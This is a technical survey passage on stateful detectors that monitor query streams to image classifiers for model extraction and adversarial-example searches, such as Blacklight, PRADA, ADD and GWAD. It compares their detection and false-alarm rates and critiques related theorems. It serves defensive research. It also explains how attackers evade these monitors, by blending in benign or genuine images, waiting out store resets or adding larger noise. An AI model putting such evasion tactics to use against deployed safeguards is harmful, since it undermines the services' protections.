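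In the later experiments, detection was also weakest, or needed the most queries, where the attacker's images resembled the training data. For ADD, these were CIFAR-10 images sent to a CIFAR-100 classifier, and for FDINet, a collection that partly overlaps with CIFAR-10. The ADD results are still less pessimistic than those of Atli and colleagues, because they show that a window of queries can expose differences that are faint in a single image. An attacker therefore has to match the whole distribution, including the class proportions, and not just send plausible pictures. None of these papers reports detection rates for an attacker who draws every image from the target's own distribution.

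Mei and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave the attacker some genuine images. An attacker facing ADD who mixed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images into a larger set of CIFAR-100 photographs got a copy with 25.9% accuracy. Training only on the target's answers to the 5,000 genuine images would have given 70.8%, and doing the same with 500 genuine images would have given 35.8%. Mei and colleagues count this as a success for ADD, because the extra photographs did not help the attacker. But ADD has no obvious way to stop an attacker who sends only genuine images, since those queries are all of the expected kind.

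An attacker who hides malicious queries among benign ones needs genuine images too. Yao and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries would have to add between 75,000 and 120,000 benign ones to get past FDINet. Unless the attacker can keep reusing the same benign images, they would have enough suitable images to train the copy on those alone. VarDetect caught most attackers whose queries were 15% malicious, but in the test on clothing images it missed those who stayed at 5%.

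How much protection remains depends on whether attackers can get such images. Mei and colleagues assume they have very few, since someone with enough data from the training distribution would have no need to steal a model. Atli and colleagues answer that search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled images for almost any task. Their position seems stronger where images are plentiful and labels are expensive, because the attacker then wants the labels. It is weaker for images that are hard to collect, such as medical scans. Atli and colleagues also consider charging in advance for large volumes of queries or limiting their rate, but expect this to burden honest customers and only slow the attacker down.

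### Honest users with unusual pictures

PRADA assumes nothing about the training data, and in experiments by Juuti and colleagues it did not flag clients who sent USPS digits to an MNIST classifier. A detector that measures distance from the training data may flag such clients.

SAME's good result on MNIST illustrates the problem. The "attack" images in that test were handwritten digits from another collection, EMNIST. A digit classifier is meant to read such images, so an honest customer could well send them. A detector that separates the two collections almost perfectly would flag that customer almost every time.

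Mei and colleagues tested ADD with unfamiliar benign images, and its detection rate dropped from 100% to 92% when USPS digits replaced MNIST digits, even with a longer window. But they chose the threshold separately for each kind of benign traffic, so that ADD would flag exactly 5% of it. An operator who sets the threshold with the classifier's own test images, as they recommend, would probably flag more than 5% of the USPS queries, and the published figures do not show how many more. Their finding that ADD lowers the service's accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points also comes from those test images, so it does not cover customers with unusual pictures, who get random labels if they cross the threshold.

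Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on simulated users who send images of classes the classifier never learned, such as new types of road sign. VarDetect flagged these users on two of the three tasks at a threshold of 0.25, the same setting at which it blocked the attacks so effectively. The researchers suggest that the operator inspect such alarms and, if they are false, add the user's images to the detector's training data.

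FDINet often flags ordinary images when it scores them individually. On average, it flagged up to 35% of benign clients' images for CIFAR-10 and up to 44% for road signs. The alarm threshold for road signs was therefore 77%, a margin that might spare a client whose images were slightly less typical than the test images, but might also spare an attacker who mixed in genuine road signs.

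## How do near-duplicate tests catch the search for an adversarial example?

An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends hundreds of variants of one picture, so most queries lie very close to an earlier one, which rarely happens with unrelated photographs. PRADA's normality test uses all of a client's distances, so many ordinary distances can mask the short ones, as they did at first in the line-search experiment on MNIST.

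A near-duplicate test looks only at the lower tail of the distribution, meaning its smallest distances. The operator measures distances in benign traffic, chooses an acceptable share α of false alarms, and finds the distance τ for which

P(benign distance < τ) = α.

Any query with a distance below τ then raises an alarm. The rest of the distribution can have any shape, so the operator doesn't need to assume a bell curve. But the test misses attacks whose queries are spaced like ordinary images, such as copying the classifier by querying it with photographs.

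### Fifty neighbours and one threshold

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a buffer of each user's past queries, limited by age or number. For every new query, it calculates the k-nearest-neighbour distance to those in the buffer and raises an alarm if the distance is below the threshold. The operator can then cancel the account at once, or wait for a random number of further queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query set off the alarm.

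A larger k widens the gap between benign and attack queries but delays the first alarm. The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours can't fall as k grows, because each added neighbour is at least as far away as the previous ones. For unrelated photographs this mean rises, while for a long run of variants it stays low until k exceeds the number of variants. Chen and colleagues plotted the threshold for CIFAR-10 against k and chose k = 50, because the threshold rose steeply up to about that value and only slightly after it.

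Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if someone sent the whole training set in random order. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the 50 with the closest neighbours determine the threshold. This rate applies to an unusually long query history. If a client has sent only 1,000 unrelated photographs, the detector has far fewer candidates for the 50 nearest neighbours, so those neighbours will usually be farther away and false alarms rarer. They say a real service may need a rate below 0.1%, although some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples accepted about 5%.

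### Training a network to recognise near copies

The detector measures these distances with a similarity encoder, which turns each picture into 256 numbers, a twelfth as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. Chen and colleagues consider keeping customers' pictures a privacy risk, and the operator can store these numbers instead.

To build the encoder, they first trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 images, which it did with 76% accuracy. They replaced its last layer with one that has 256 outputs and continued training with a contrastive loss, a penalty that depends on how far apart the network places pairs of images:

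L = ‖E(x) − E(x⁺)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(y) − E(y⁻)‖²).

Here x⁺ is an altered copy of the training image x, for instance a slightly rotated or brightened one, and y and y⁻ are two different training images. The first term pulls x and x⁺ together, and the second pushes y and y⁻ away from each other until they are at least m apart.

Chen and colleagues used m = √10, or about 3.16. If the encoder places a copy at distance 1 from its original, the pair adds 1 to the loss. Two different images at distance 2 add 10 − 4 = 6, and at distance 3.2 they add nothing. Because two different images may both show dogs, the encoder has to separate pictures that a classifier's features might place close together. It also has to ignore changes that leave the picture recognisably the same.

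### One alarm for every 51 queries

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on two label-only attacks, the label-only version of NES and the Boundary Attack. The attacker had to make a CIFAR-10 classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label to an image without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. They let each attack continue after an alarm to count the alarms it caused before succeeding.

| Attack | Attacks that succeeded | Mean queries | Mean alarms | Queries per alarm |
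|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51.1 |

The last column is nearly the same for both attacks because the detector clears its buffer after every alarm and cannot test another query until the 51st. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which considers the same detector for attackers who make a model do a different task, also gives the maximum as one alarm per k + 1 queries. Both attacks reached this maximum, so nearly every query the detector could test set off an alarm.

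The number of alarms therefore measures how many queries an attack sends. NES caused 22 times as many alarms as the Boundary Attack because it sent 22 times as many queries, not because its queries were easier to recognise. A more efficient attack causes fewer alarms even if the detector works perfectly. In the *Blacklight* experiments, HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries to succeed against a CIFAR-10 classifier, and an attack of that length can cause at most 18 alarms.

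*Blacklight* gives the example of an attack that took 328 queries. The detector flagged six of them, and the attacker got answers to the rest. If the operator cancelled an account at each alarm, the attacker would lose six accounts. If the operator only refuses to answer flagged queries, the attacker loses just those six answers and can usually carry on.

The same paper reports that PRADA also detected query-based searches, but only after 111 to 115 queries, compared with 52 to 54 for the detector of Chen and colleagues. Each detected the searches nearly as early as its design allows.

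### Encoders against model extraction

An extraction attacker who computes new images from a few real ones also sends near copies. A Jacobian step can move a copy at least as far from its original in pixel distance as some pairs of photographs are from each other. But a person would still recognise the picture, so a similarity encoder should place the copy near its original.

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) applied a similarity encoder to this problem. The encoder was built with adversarial training, which searches for the small input changes that most increase a network's error and trains the network to withstand them. In a similarity encoder, this is meant to keep the encodings of an image and its altered copy close together even when an attacker has chosen the alteration. SEAT looks for accounts whose queries suggest extraction, and Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring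 against Distributed Model Extraction*, groups it with PRADA among the detectors that flag individual accounts.

Yao and colleagues included SEAT in their comparison with FDINet. They initialized SEAT's encoder from the protected classifier, trained the encoder for another 20 rounds, and chose a threshold that gave few false alarms on validation data. The table shows the share of 500-query batches that SEAT flagged. DFME is an extraction attack that trains a generator.

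| Classifier | Jacobian step | Random targets | Knockoff Nets | DFME | False positive rate (batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 90% | 55% | 75% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 74% | 77% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| CelebA | 89% | 79% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 69% | 73% | 62% | 81% | 2% |

On CIFAR-10, PRADA caught all the Jacobian batches in this comparison but also flagged 36% of benign ones, so SEAT's 91% with no false alarms is the better result. But SEAT needs long batches. With 50 queries, it caught only 9% of the Jacobian batches on CIFAR-10. A batch of 500 contains about 100 times as many pairs of images as a batch of 50, so it is much more likely to include near copies.

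The results for Knockoff Nets are harder to interpret. Ordinary photographs should contain few near copies, which fits the 0% for CelebA. The 55% to 65% for the other classifiers may mean that the encoder placed unfamiliar photographs close together because it had not learned to tell them apart. If so, SEAT was partly detecting unfamiliar images, as FDINet does. The comparison also comes from a paper that proposes a competing detector and uses its own version of SEAT's encoder, so the original may perform differently.

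### Replacing distances with shared hashes

An exact nearest-neighbour search compares each new query with every stored one, so it takes longer as the record grows. According to *Blacklight*, comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others by pixel distance took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Encodings are smaller, but with a million stored CIFAR-10 images, the detector of Chen and colleagues still took about 240 times as long as the classifier. PRADA took about 68 times as long. A large service may have to check far more than a million images, since Facebook's moderation systems process around 300 million a day.

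Blacklight replaces the distance with a count of matching image fragments, which it finds in four steps.

1. It quantises the pixels, meaning that it rounds their values to a few levels. The default step is 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which leaves six levels and removes most tiny changes.
2. It writes the pixel values in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. With windows of 20 values, a CIFAR-10 image yields 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping fragments.
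3. It applies a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-3, to each fragment together with a secret random value called a salt. Identical fragments give identical hashes, while any difference gives a completely different one. The salt prevents outsiders from calculating the hashes themselves.
4. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of one earlier query, it flags the new query.

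The table shows a small example with eight grey pixels, windows of three pixels and made-up two-digit hashes. The fingerprint consists of the four largest hashes, and two fingerprints match if they share more than two hashes.

| | Image A | Variant of A | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 51, 130, 210, 215, 90, 30, 20 | 14, 48, 131, 208, 213, 92, 28, 22 | 160, 175, 250, 110, 70, 85, 230, 120 |
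| Quantised values | 0 1 2 4 4 1 0 0 | 0 0 2 4 4 1 0 0 | 3 3 5 2 1 1 4 2 |
| Fragments | 012, 124, 244, 441, 410, 100 | 002, 024, 244, 441, 410, 100 | 335, 352, 521, 211, 114, 142 |
| Hashes | 17, 83, 64, 29, 95, 52 | 38, 71, 64, 29, 95, 52 | 46, 88, 13, 77, 60, 91 |
| Fingerprint | 95, 83, 64, 52 | 95, 71, 64, 52 | 91, 88, 77, 60 |
| Hashes shared with A | – | 3 (match) | 0 |

All eight pixels differ between A and its variant, but only the second pixel crosses a rounding boundary, from 51 to 48. This changes two of the six fragments and one of the four hashes in the fingerprint.

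Keeping the largest hashes works as a repeatable random sample of an image's fragments. The hash function assigns numbers to fragments unpredictably, so the largest hashes can come from anywhere in the picture. But if two images share a fragment with a large hash, it will probably appear in both fingerprints. If each fingerprint instead held 50 fragments chosen independently at random, the two would share almost nothing even if the images were identical.

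The fingerprint doesn't record where in the picture a fragment came from, so about three quarters of a CIFAR-10 picture's fragments still match after a sideways shift of one pixel, although the pixel distance may increase sharply.

*Blacklight* gives an upper bound on the probability of a match. If D of the 3,053 fragments differ between two images, it is the probability that a random draw of 50 fragments contains more than 25 of the shared ones:

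P(match) ≤ Σ C(3053 − D, j) · C(D, 50 − j) / C(3053, 50), summed over j = 26 to 50,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bound is about 99.8% if 30% of the fragments differ, 44% if half differ and 0.1% if 70% differ. Match rates measured on CIFAR-10 followed it closely. The count of shared hashes therefore separates images that have most of their fragments in common from those that do not, with a fairly narrow uncertain range between them.

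Queries from a gradient estimate fall well inside the first group. Two NES samples with noise of σ = 0.001 typically differ by about 0.3 brightness levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about 0.6% of them round to different values in the two samples. The probability that a window of 20 values is the same in both is then 0.994²⁰, or about 89%, so the two fingerprints should share about 45 of their 50 hashes.

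Blacklight stores the hashes in a table that lists which earlier queries contained each one. To find a match, it looks up a new query's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears. The time this takes hardly depends on the number of stored queries, and in the experiments it was a few milliseconds with 100,000 fingerprints stored.

Hashing saves more time than space when the images are small. A fingerprint of 50 hashes at 32 bytes each takes up 1,600 bytes. That is about half the size of a CIFAR-10 image stored at one byte per value, but about 1% of the size of a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image. For 300 million queries a day, the fingerprints would fill about 480 gigabytes. Blacklight limits the total by clearing its records every day or two.

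### How well Blacklight performed

The first version of *Blacklight* tests five attacks on classifiers for digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. When it refused to answer the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The version published in 2022 covers eight attacks. On average, Blacklight raised its first alarm after two to nine queries for seven of them and after just under 50 for the Boundary Attack.

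The next table compares Blacklight with the detector of Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10. In each pair, the first figure is for Chen and colleagues' detector and the second is for Blacklight. ECO is a search that uses the service's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient.

| Attack | Mean queries to first alarm | Detection rate (queries) | Attacks that succeed if the service rejects flagged queries |
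|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 52 / 2 | 1.8% / 98.4% | 97% / 0% |
| NES with labels | 52 / 2 | 1.3% / 98.4% | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 54 / 28 | 1.0% / 68.8% | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 53 / 2 | 1.8% / 99.6% | 78% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 52 / 6 | 1.7% / 96.4% | 100% / 0% |

Most of the 50-fold difference between these figures comes from the detectors' rules for storing queries and raising alarms, not from how well hashes and encoders recognise near copies. Chen and colleagues' detector clears its buffer after every alarm, so it cannot flag more than 1.96% of queries. Blacklight keeps its records and needs only one earlier match, so it can flag the second query and every one after that. A fairer test of the encoder would use a smaller k and keep the buffer, though this would take more computation and might raise more false alarms.

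Blacklight caught the Boundary Attack later than the other attacks and flagged fewer of its queries. The Boundary Attack's steps start large and shrink as the search proceeds, so its early queries differ more from each other. This may also explain why the detector of Chen and colleagues flagged only 1.0% of Boundary Attack queries here, about half of its maximum. The detector reached its maximum in their own experiment, but the attack there was much longer and probably spent more of its queries on small steps.

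Blacklight's developers also simulated attacks that need far fewer queries by keeping only some evenly spaced queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89% of Boundary Attacks and all attacks of the other types. With ten left, it detected every ECO attack and 91% of HopSkipJump attacks, but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks. A real ten-query attack might use different spacing, so the simulation mainly shows how little history Blacklight needs when the queries still resemble each other. Chen and colleagues' detector could not have raised an alarm at either query count.

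Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign queries at its default threshold of 25 shared hashes. On CIFAR-10 the false positive rate rounded to 0.0%, and lowering the threshold to 15 raised it to 0.74%. Images with large uniform areas contain many identical fragments, so Blacklight uses windows of 50 values instead of 20 for MNIST digits, which have a black background.

These rates come from collections of mostly unrelated pictures, so they do not apply to honest users who send successive camera images. Hooda and colleagues derive a general limit on how well similarity-based detectors can combine high detection rates with few false alarms.

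### Hashes that change only slightly

Any change to an input completely changes its cryptographic hash, so Blacklight has to round the pixels and cut the image into fragments. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) instead uses perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar hashes. A simple perceptual hash might divide an image into four areas and record a 1 for each area that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. If the areas have brightness 200, 90, 150 and 60, the average is 125 and the hash is 1010. Brightening the whole image by 10 raises the average to 135 and leaves the hash unchanged.

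PIHA produces a sequence of such hashes for each query and compares it with the sequences of earlier queries. According to Pusan National University, where the method was developed, the sequence is designed to stay the same under small perturbations and changes of colour. PIHA is therefore meant to provide the same tolerance as a similarity encoder without having to train one. However, a perceptual hash discards much of the picture, so two different photographs with a similar layout may get similar hashes. If the detector has to accept hashes that are close but not identical, it also needs a more complex search than Blacklight's table lookup, which finds only exact matches.

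### Comparing the changes between queries

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that attackers who know how these detectors work have defeated several of them. In newer detectors, researchers have tried to use better encoders or more of the information in the query record.

*AdvQDet* (2024) also uses a similarity encoder, which it adapts by prompt tuning (training a small set of additional inputs to an existing network) combined with contrastive and adversarial training. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries in a graph and examines the pattern of links. It uses simple statistics to pick out suspicious graphs, then passes them to a trained classifier. To save memory, it moves benign queries to disk and keeps only suspicious ones in memory. Unlike the distance to the nearest query, a graph can distinguish many variants of one image from a few similar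 pairs.

Park and colleagues look at the direction in which each query differs from the one before. For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, they calculate the updates δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂ and the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖).

The cosine is 1 if both updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the size of the updates, only on the angle between them, which a closeness test ignores.

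Gradient estimation produces characteristic values. Suppose an attacker adds independent noise u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image. With thousands of pixels, the three noise vectors have almost the same length r and are almost at right angles to each other, an effect that the supplement to *Mind the Gap* attributes to the same kind of concentration that makes random distances bunch together. The updates are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Their product is −r², because only u₂ appears in both, and each has length √2·r. The cosine is therefore

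−r² / (√2·r × √2·r) = −0.5.

Because NES both adds and subtracts each noise vector, three successive queries are x + u₁, x − u₁ and x + u₂, with updates −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. Their product is −2r² and their lengths are 2r and √2·r, which gives

−2r² / (2r × √2·r) = −0.707.

Park and colleagues found peaks in recorded attacks at −0.5 for HopSkipJump and −0.707 for NES. HopSkipJump also has peaks at 1 and −1, which fit its binary searches because all the points in a binary search lie on one line.

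Benign cosines should also centre near −0.5, because the same calculation applies to unrelated photographs if u₁, u₂ and u₃ stand for their differences from an average image. The value alone therefore does not identify an attack, but the attack's cosines are less spread out. The cosine between two independent noise vectors with 3,072 values is typically within about 0.02 of zero, which makes the attack's peak narrow. Photographs vary mostly along a few patterns and differ in contrast, so the angles between their updates vary widely. Park and colleagues did find this wide variation in benign cosines. Images of random pixels would also produce a narrow peak at −0.5, but few honest customers would send them.

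The GWAD detector collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram with 201 bins, and a small neural network classifies the histogram as benign or as one of six known attacks. Filling the histogram takes 258 queries, so GWAD probably reacts more slowly than Blacklight. It also needs an attacker's queries in sequence, since images from other users would change the updates.

In tests on classifiers not used to train it, with 100,000 queries per attack, GWAD's detection rate was at least 99.4% for all six attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was less reliable at naming the attack. On CIFAR-10, it recognised all the data from SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time, as hostile, but attributed only 5.6% of it to SimBA. The training data included the same six attacks, so these results show that GWAD works across classifiers, but not how well it would detect a search with a different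 pattern of updates.

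## Why does catching more attacks mean stopping more ordinary users?

A near-duplicate test's main setting is the threshold at which two images count as similar, and it applies to attackers and honest users alike. In one *Blacklight* experiment, attackers could change CIFAR-10 images four times as much as usual, and the detector caught only 40% of Boundary Attacks. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 raised that to 95%, but it also raised the share of benign queries flagged from 0.0% to 0.74%. Against HopSkipJump, the lower threshold caused the same false alarms, but the detector still caught only 40% of attacks.

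Hooda and colleagues asked whether every detector that compares queries faces this trade-off. They proved one theorem about a simplified detector that rounds pixel values and another about encoders that roughly preserve distances. They then measured the trade-off on real images, and these measurements are better evidence than the theorems.

### Rounding images to a grid

The simplified detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number. It flags a query only if it rounds to the same grid point as an earlier query. Every natural image x has its own grid point p and differs from it in each value by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker sends x and then a copy x + δ, where δ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation β. In this model, a natural image counts as a false positive if it rounds to a grid point other than p, where it may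 collide with another image.

According to the theorem, the share of copies that the detector catches, α_det, has an upper limit. The limit falls if the attacker adds more noise or if the false positive rate, α_fp, is lower:

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))ᵈ · (1 − α_fp),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

The detector misses the copy if x and x + δ round to different points. One way for this to happen is that x rounds to p and the copy does not. The probability that x rounds to p is 1 − α_fp. The copy is then least likely to escape if x lies exactly on p, in which case it escapes whenever at least one value of δ is larger than 0.5 in size. So

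α_det ≤ 1 − P(at least one |δᵢ| > 0.5) · (1 − α_fp).

The last step of the published proof mistakenly replaces this probability with (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))ᵈ, which is the probability that *every* value is larger than 0.5 in size. The correct expression, for at least one value being that large, is 1 − (2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)ᵈ. Because it is less likely that every value is that large, the published formula subtracts too little from 1. The theorem is still true, but its limit is higher than it needs to be.

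With two values per image, β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the published limit is 90% and the corrected one is 47%. For an image with 3,072 values, the published limit is practically 100% at any realistic noise level, so it is uninformative. For the same image, the corrected limit falls from 99.8% at β = 0.1 to 8% at β = 0.15.

Even the corrected formula doesn't describe a choice an operator could make, because the theorem keeps the grid fixed. An operator who wanted to catch more copies would use a coarser grid. In this model, false positives become more common only if σ grows, and detection then gets worse too, because natural images lie nearer the edges of their grid cells, where the attacker's noise pushes them out more easily.

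### Encoders that preserve distance

The more general theorem covers any encoder H for which

K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all pairs of images. The Lipschitz constants K_L and K_U are the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder can multiply a distance. The detector flags a query whose features lie within τ of an earlier query's features. If M is the mean distance between two natural images, then

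α_det ≤ F_d( (K_U/K_L) · (M/β) · 1/(1 − α_fp) ).

Here F_d(z) is the probability that a vector of d independent standard normal numbers has length at most z. This length follows a chi distribution. Detection becomes harder when the attacker's noise is large compared with the usual distance between images, and a lower false positive rate makes the limit stricter.

The proof has four steps.

1. The detector catches the copy if ‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ. This feature distance is at least K_L‖δ‖, so the detector can only catch copies with ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.
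2. The length ‖δ‖ is β times a chi-distributed number. Therefore α_det ≤ F_d(τ/(K_L·β)).
3. Two natural images no more than τ/K_U apart always match, because the encoder multiplies their distance by at most K_U. The share of pairs that do not match, 1 − α_fp, is therefore at most P(‖x₁ − x₂‖ > τ/K_U).
4. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative and has mean M exceeds a with probability at most M/a. With a = τ/K_U, this gives 1 − α_fp ≤ K_U·M/τ, or τ ≤ K_U·M/(1 − α_fp). Putting the largest allowed τ into step 2 gives the theorem.

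For CIFAR-sized images, the chi distribution has a mean of 55.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so if the two Lipschitz constants are equal, the limit stays near 100% until β reaches about M/55 and then drops abruptly. The table assumes M = 20, somewhat less than the value of 22.6 for images of random pixels.

| Noise β | Limit on detection if α_fp = 0.1% | Limit on detection if α_fp = 5% |
|---|---|---|
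| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.36 | 61% | 100% |
| 0.37 | 3% | 98% |
| 0.38 | below 0.1% | 49% |

Noise of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 would obscure the picture, because it is about as large as the typical difference between the same pixel in two unrelated images. At β = 0.01, which is ten times the noise in the NES example, the theorem allows a detector to catch every copy with no false positives.

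Markov's inequality is the weak step because it uses only the mean distance, whereas false alarms depend on the smallest distances. Chen and colleagues found that few photographs had a k-nearest-neighbour distance below 5.07, which gives a more useful estimate. Two noisy copies of one image are typically √2 · β · 55.4 apart, which exceeds 5.07 once β is above 0.065. A pixel-based test with that threshold would therefore start to miss copies at less than a fifth of the noise that the theorem requires.

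The theorem gives no useful limit for the encoders in actual use. Chen and colleagues' encoder turns 3,072 numbers into 256, and a continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions must give some different images identical features. K_L is then zero, so K_U/K_L is infinite and the limit is 100% for any β. Blacklight's rounding also gives some different images the same fingerprint.

Hooda and colleagues acknowledged that the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA are not continuous, and estimated the constants K_U and K_L from 10,000 pairs of an image and a noisy copy. On ImageNet, the ratio of feature distance to pixel distance varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight. They took this as a sign that K_U/K_L was larger and detection potentially better, and PIHA did detect more in the accompanying test. But a larger K_U/K_L only raises the upper limit on detection, so an encoder with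 a very large ratio could still be useless.

### Curves measured on a million images

For their main experiment, Hooda and colleagues drew a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the collection of 80 million small images that CIFAR-10 comes from. They calculated false positive rates for Blacklight's and PIHA's features at many thresholds. For PIHA on ImageNet, they extrapolated from 100,000 images because the full calculation was too slow. To measure detection, they added noise to 100 images at four levels of β.

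In all four combinations of detector and collection, a higher detection rate came with a higher false positive rate. This is partly guaranteed, because a looser threshold flags everything a stricter one does and usually more, so loosening the threshold can't lower either rate.

With more noise, the detectors needed a higher false positive rate to catch the same share of copies, and on ImageNet both did badly once β exceeded 0.01. The detectors therefore face this trade-off even at noise levels where the theorem still allows perfect detection. PIHA did better than Blacklight on TinyImages.

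Using more noise also makes an attacker's gradient estimates less useful. Hooda and colleagues found that following gradients estimated with a larger β increased the classifier's error less. This is plausible because widely spaced samples measure the average slope over a large region instead of the slope at the current image.

The paper's theorem on this point can't be correct as stated. It implies that when β is very small, the combined size of the changes measured from k noise samples is almost certainly close to the length of the true gradient. But those changes shrink in proportion to β, so their combined size must approach zero. The experiment does not depend on the theorem.

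### Rare matches in a large store

Hooda and colleagues define the false positive rate as the probability that two natural images match, and the formal analysis in *Blacklight* does the same. But a service compares each new image with everything in its store. If each comparison has probability p of a false match, and the m stored images are independent, the probability that a benign query raises an alarm is

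1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≈ 1 − e^(−pm).

This formula is the same as the one for the minimum distance, because a query is flagged if its closest stored neighbour is too close. The last column of the table is based on 300 million images a day, the number that Facebook's moderation systems process.

| False match rate per pair | 1,000 stored images | 1 million stored images | 300 million stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
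| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1 in a trillion | practically 0% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

If an honest query has a one-in-a-million chance p of falling within the threshold distance τ of a given stored image, a detector with a million stored images would flag about 63% of honest queries. To keep that percentage constant as the store grows, the operator has to lower p in proportion by making τ smaller. If the images have an intrinsic dimension of 10, p is proportional to τ¹⁰ for small τ, so a store 1,000 times as large needs a threshold about half as large. The detector then misses attacks that it would have caught with a smaller store.

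Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports this trade-off in PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that platforms use to recognise known illegal pictures. When 202,599 celebrity photographs were compared with each other at a distance threshold of 175, 32 pairs of visibly different pictures matched. Lowering the threshold to 150 reduced these false matches to one, but increased the share of genuine near copies that PhotoDNA missed from 17.8% to 24.1%.

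They then converted the match rate per pair into the share of pictures with at least one false match. At the threshold of 175, they estimated this share at 0.16% in a collection of 1 million pictures, 1.6% in 10 million and 16.1% in 100 million, although their formula gives about 15% for 100 million. These figures count both pictures in a matching pair, but a query monitor flags only the later one. The pictures' content also mattered, since the same tests produced no false matches on photographs without people.

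Blacklight (2022) reports a similar measurement. The detector received a million random ImageNet pictures, with no clearing of its records, and flagged 0.37% of them. On average, half a million pictures were already stored when a new one arrived, so the false match rate was about 1 in 135 million per pair. At that rate, the detector would flag about 0.02% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which is consistent with the rate below 0.1% in the standard tests.

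With 10 million stored pictures, the same match rate would flag 7% of benign queries, and with 300 million it would flag 89%. These estimates are probably too high because false matches are not independent. A picture with a large plain background may match many others, while a detailed one may match none. Still, a rate measured on a small test collection does not directly apply to a large service.

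*Blacklight* recommends resetting the store regularly to keep it small, but this also helps a patient attacker, who can stop after each rejected query and continue after the next reset. In a simulation against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets on average, which would take about three years with daily resets. Hourly resets would make the store 24 times smaller, but the attack would then take only 46 days.

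Even a low false positive rate per query can leave the operator with mostly false alarms. *Blacklight* estimates that a service would receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. At 10 million queries a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 10,000 honest queries daily. One HopSkipJump attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier takes about 1,000 queries, so it would add at most about 1,000 alarms.

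### Honest users who send near copies

So far, the benign images have mostly been unrelated to each other. Blacklight also reports a test on Flickr photographs that shared a search term, with 80,000 photographs for each of 20 terms and exact duplicates removed. The false positive rate averaged 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Random ImageNet pictures had the same 0.37% rate, but with a store about 12 times as large, so two pictures with the same search term were roughly 12 times as likely to match as two random ones.

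Blacklight flagged 1.74% of about 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities, again without exact duplicates. A simple perceptual hash, which is less sensitive to small changes, flagged 67% of them.

A fixed camera is a harder case because most of the picture stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 sequences with its default CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its default ImageNet settings.

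This result is less at odds with the 1.74% than it looks. If alarms are independent and one flagged frame is enough to flag a sequence, a rate of 1.74% per frame becomes 58% per 50-frame sequence. The unchanging background probably explains much of the remaining difference, since most of the image fragments that Blacklight hashes would be the same in every frame.

The consequences for the camera's owner depend on how the operator responds. *Blacklight* recommends rejecting flagged queries instead of closing accounts, and argues that false positives then have little effect on benign users. That is reasonable for someone who has one holiday picture in a thousand rejected, but a shop whose camera sends almost the same view all day might get an answer for the first frame and few of the others.

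A distance threshold can't separate a camera's queries from an attacker's if both sets of images are equally close together. Some newer detectors therefore use information beyond the distance to the nearest query. In the graphs of *Query Provenance Analysis*, an attacker's queries spread out around one image and then move on to the next. Camera frames would more likely form a chain, because each frame usually resembles the one just before it.

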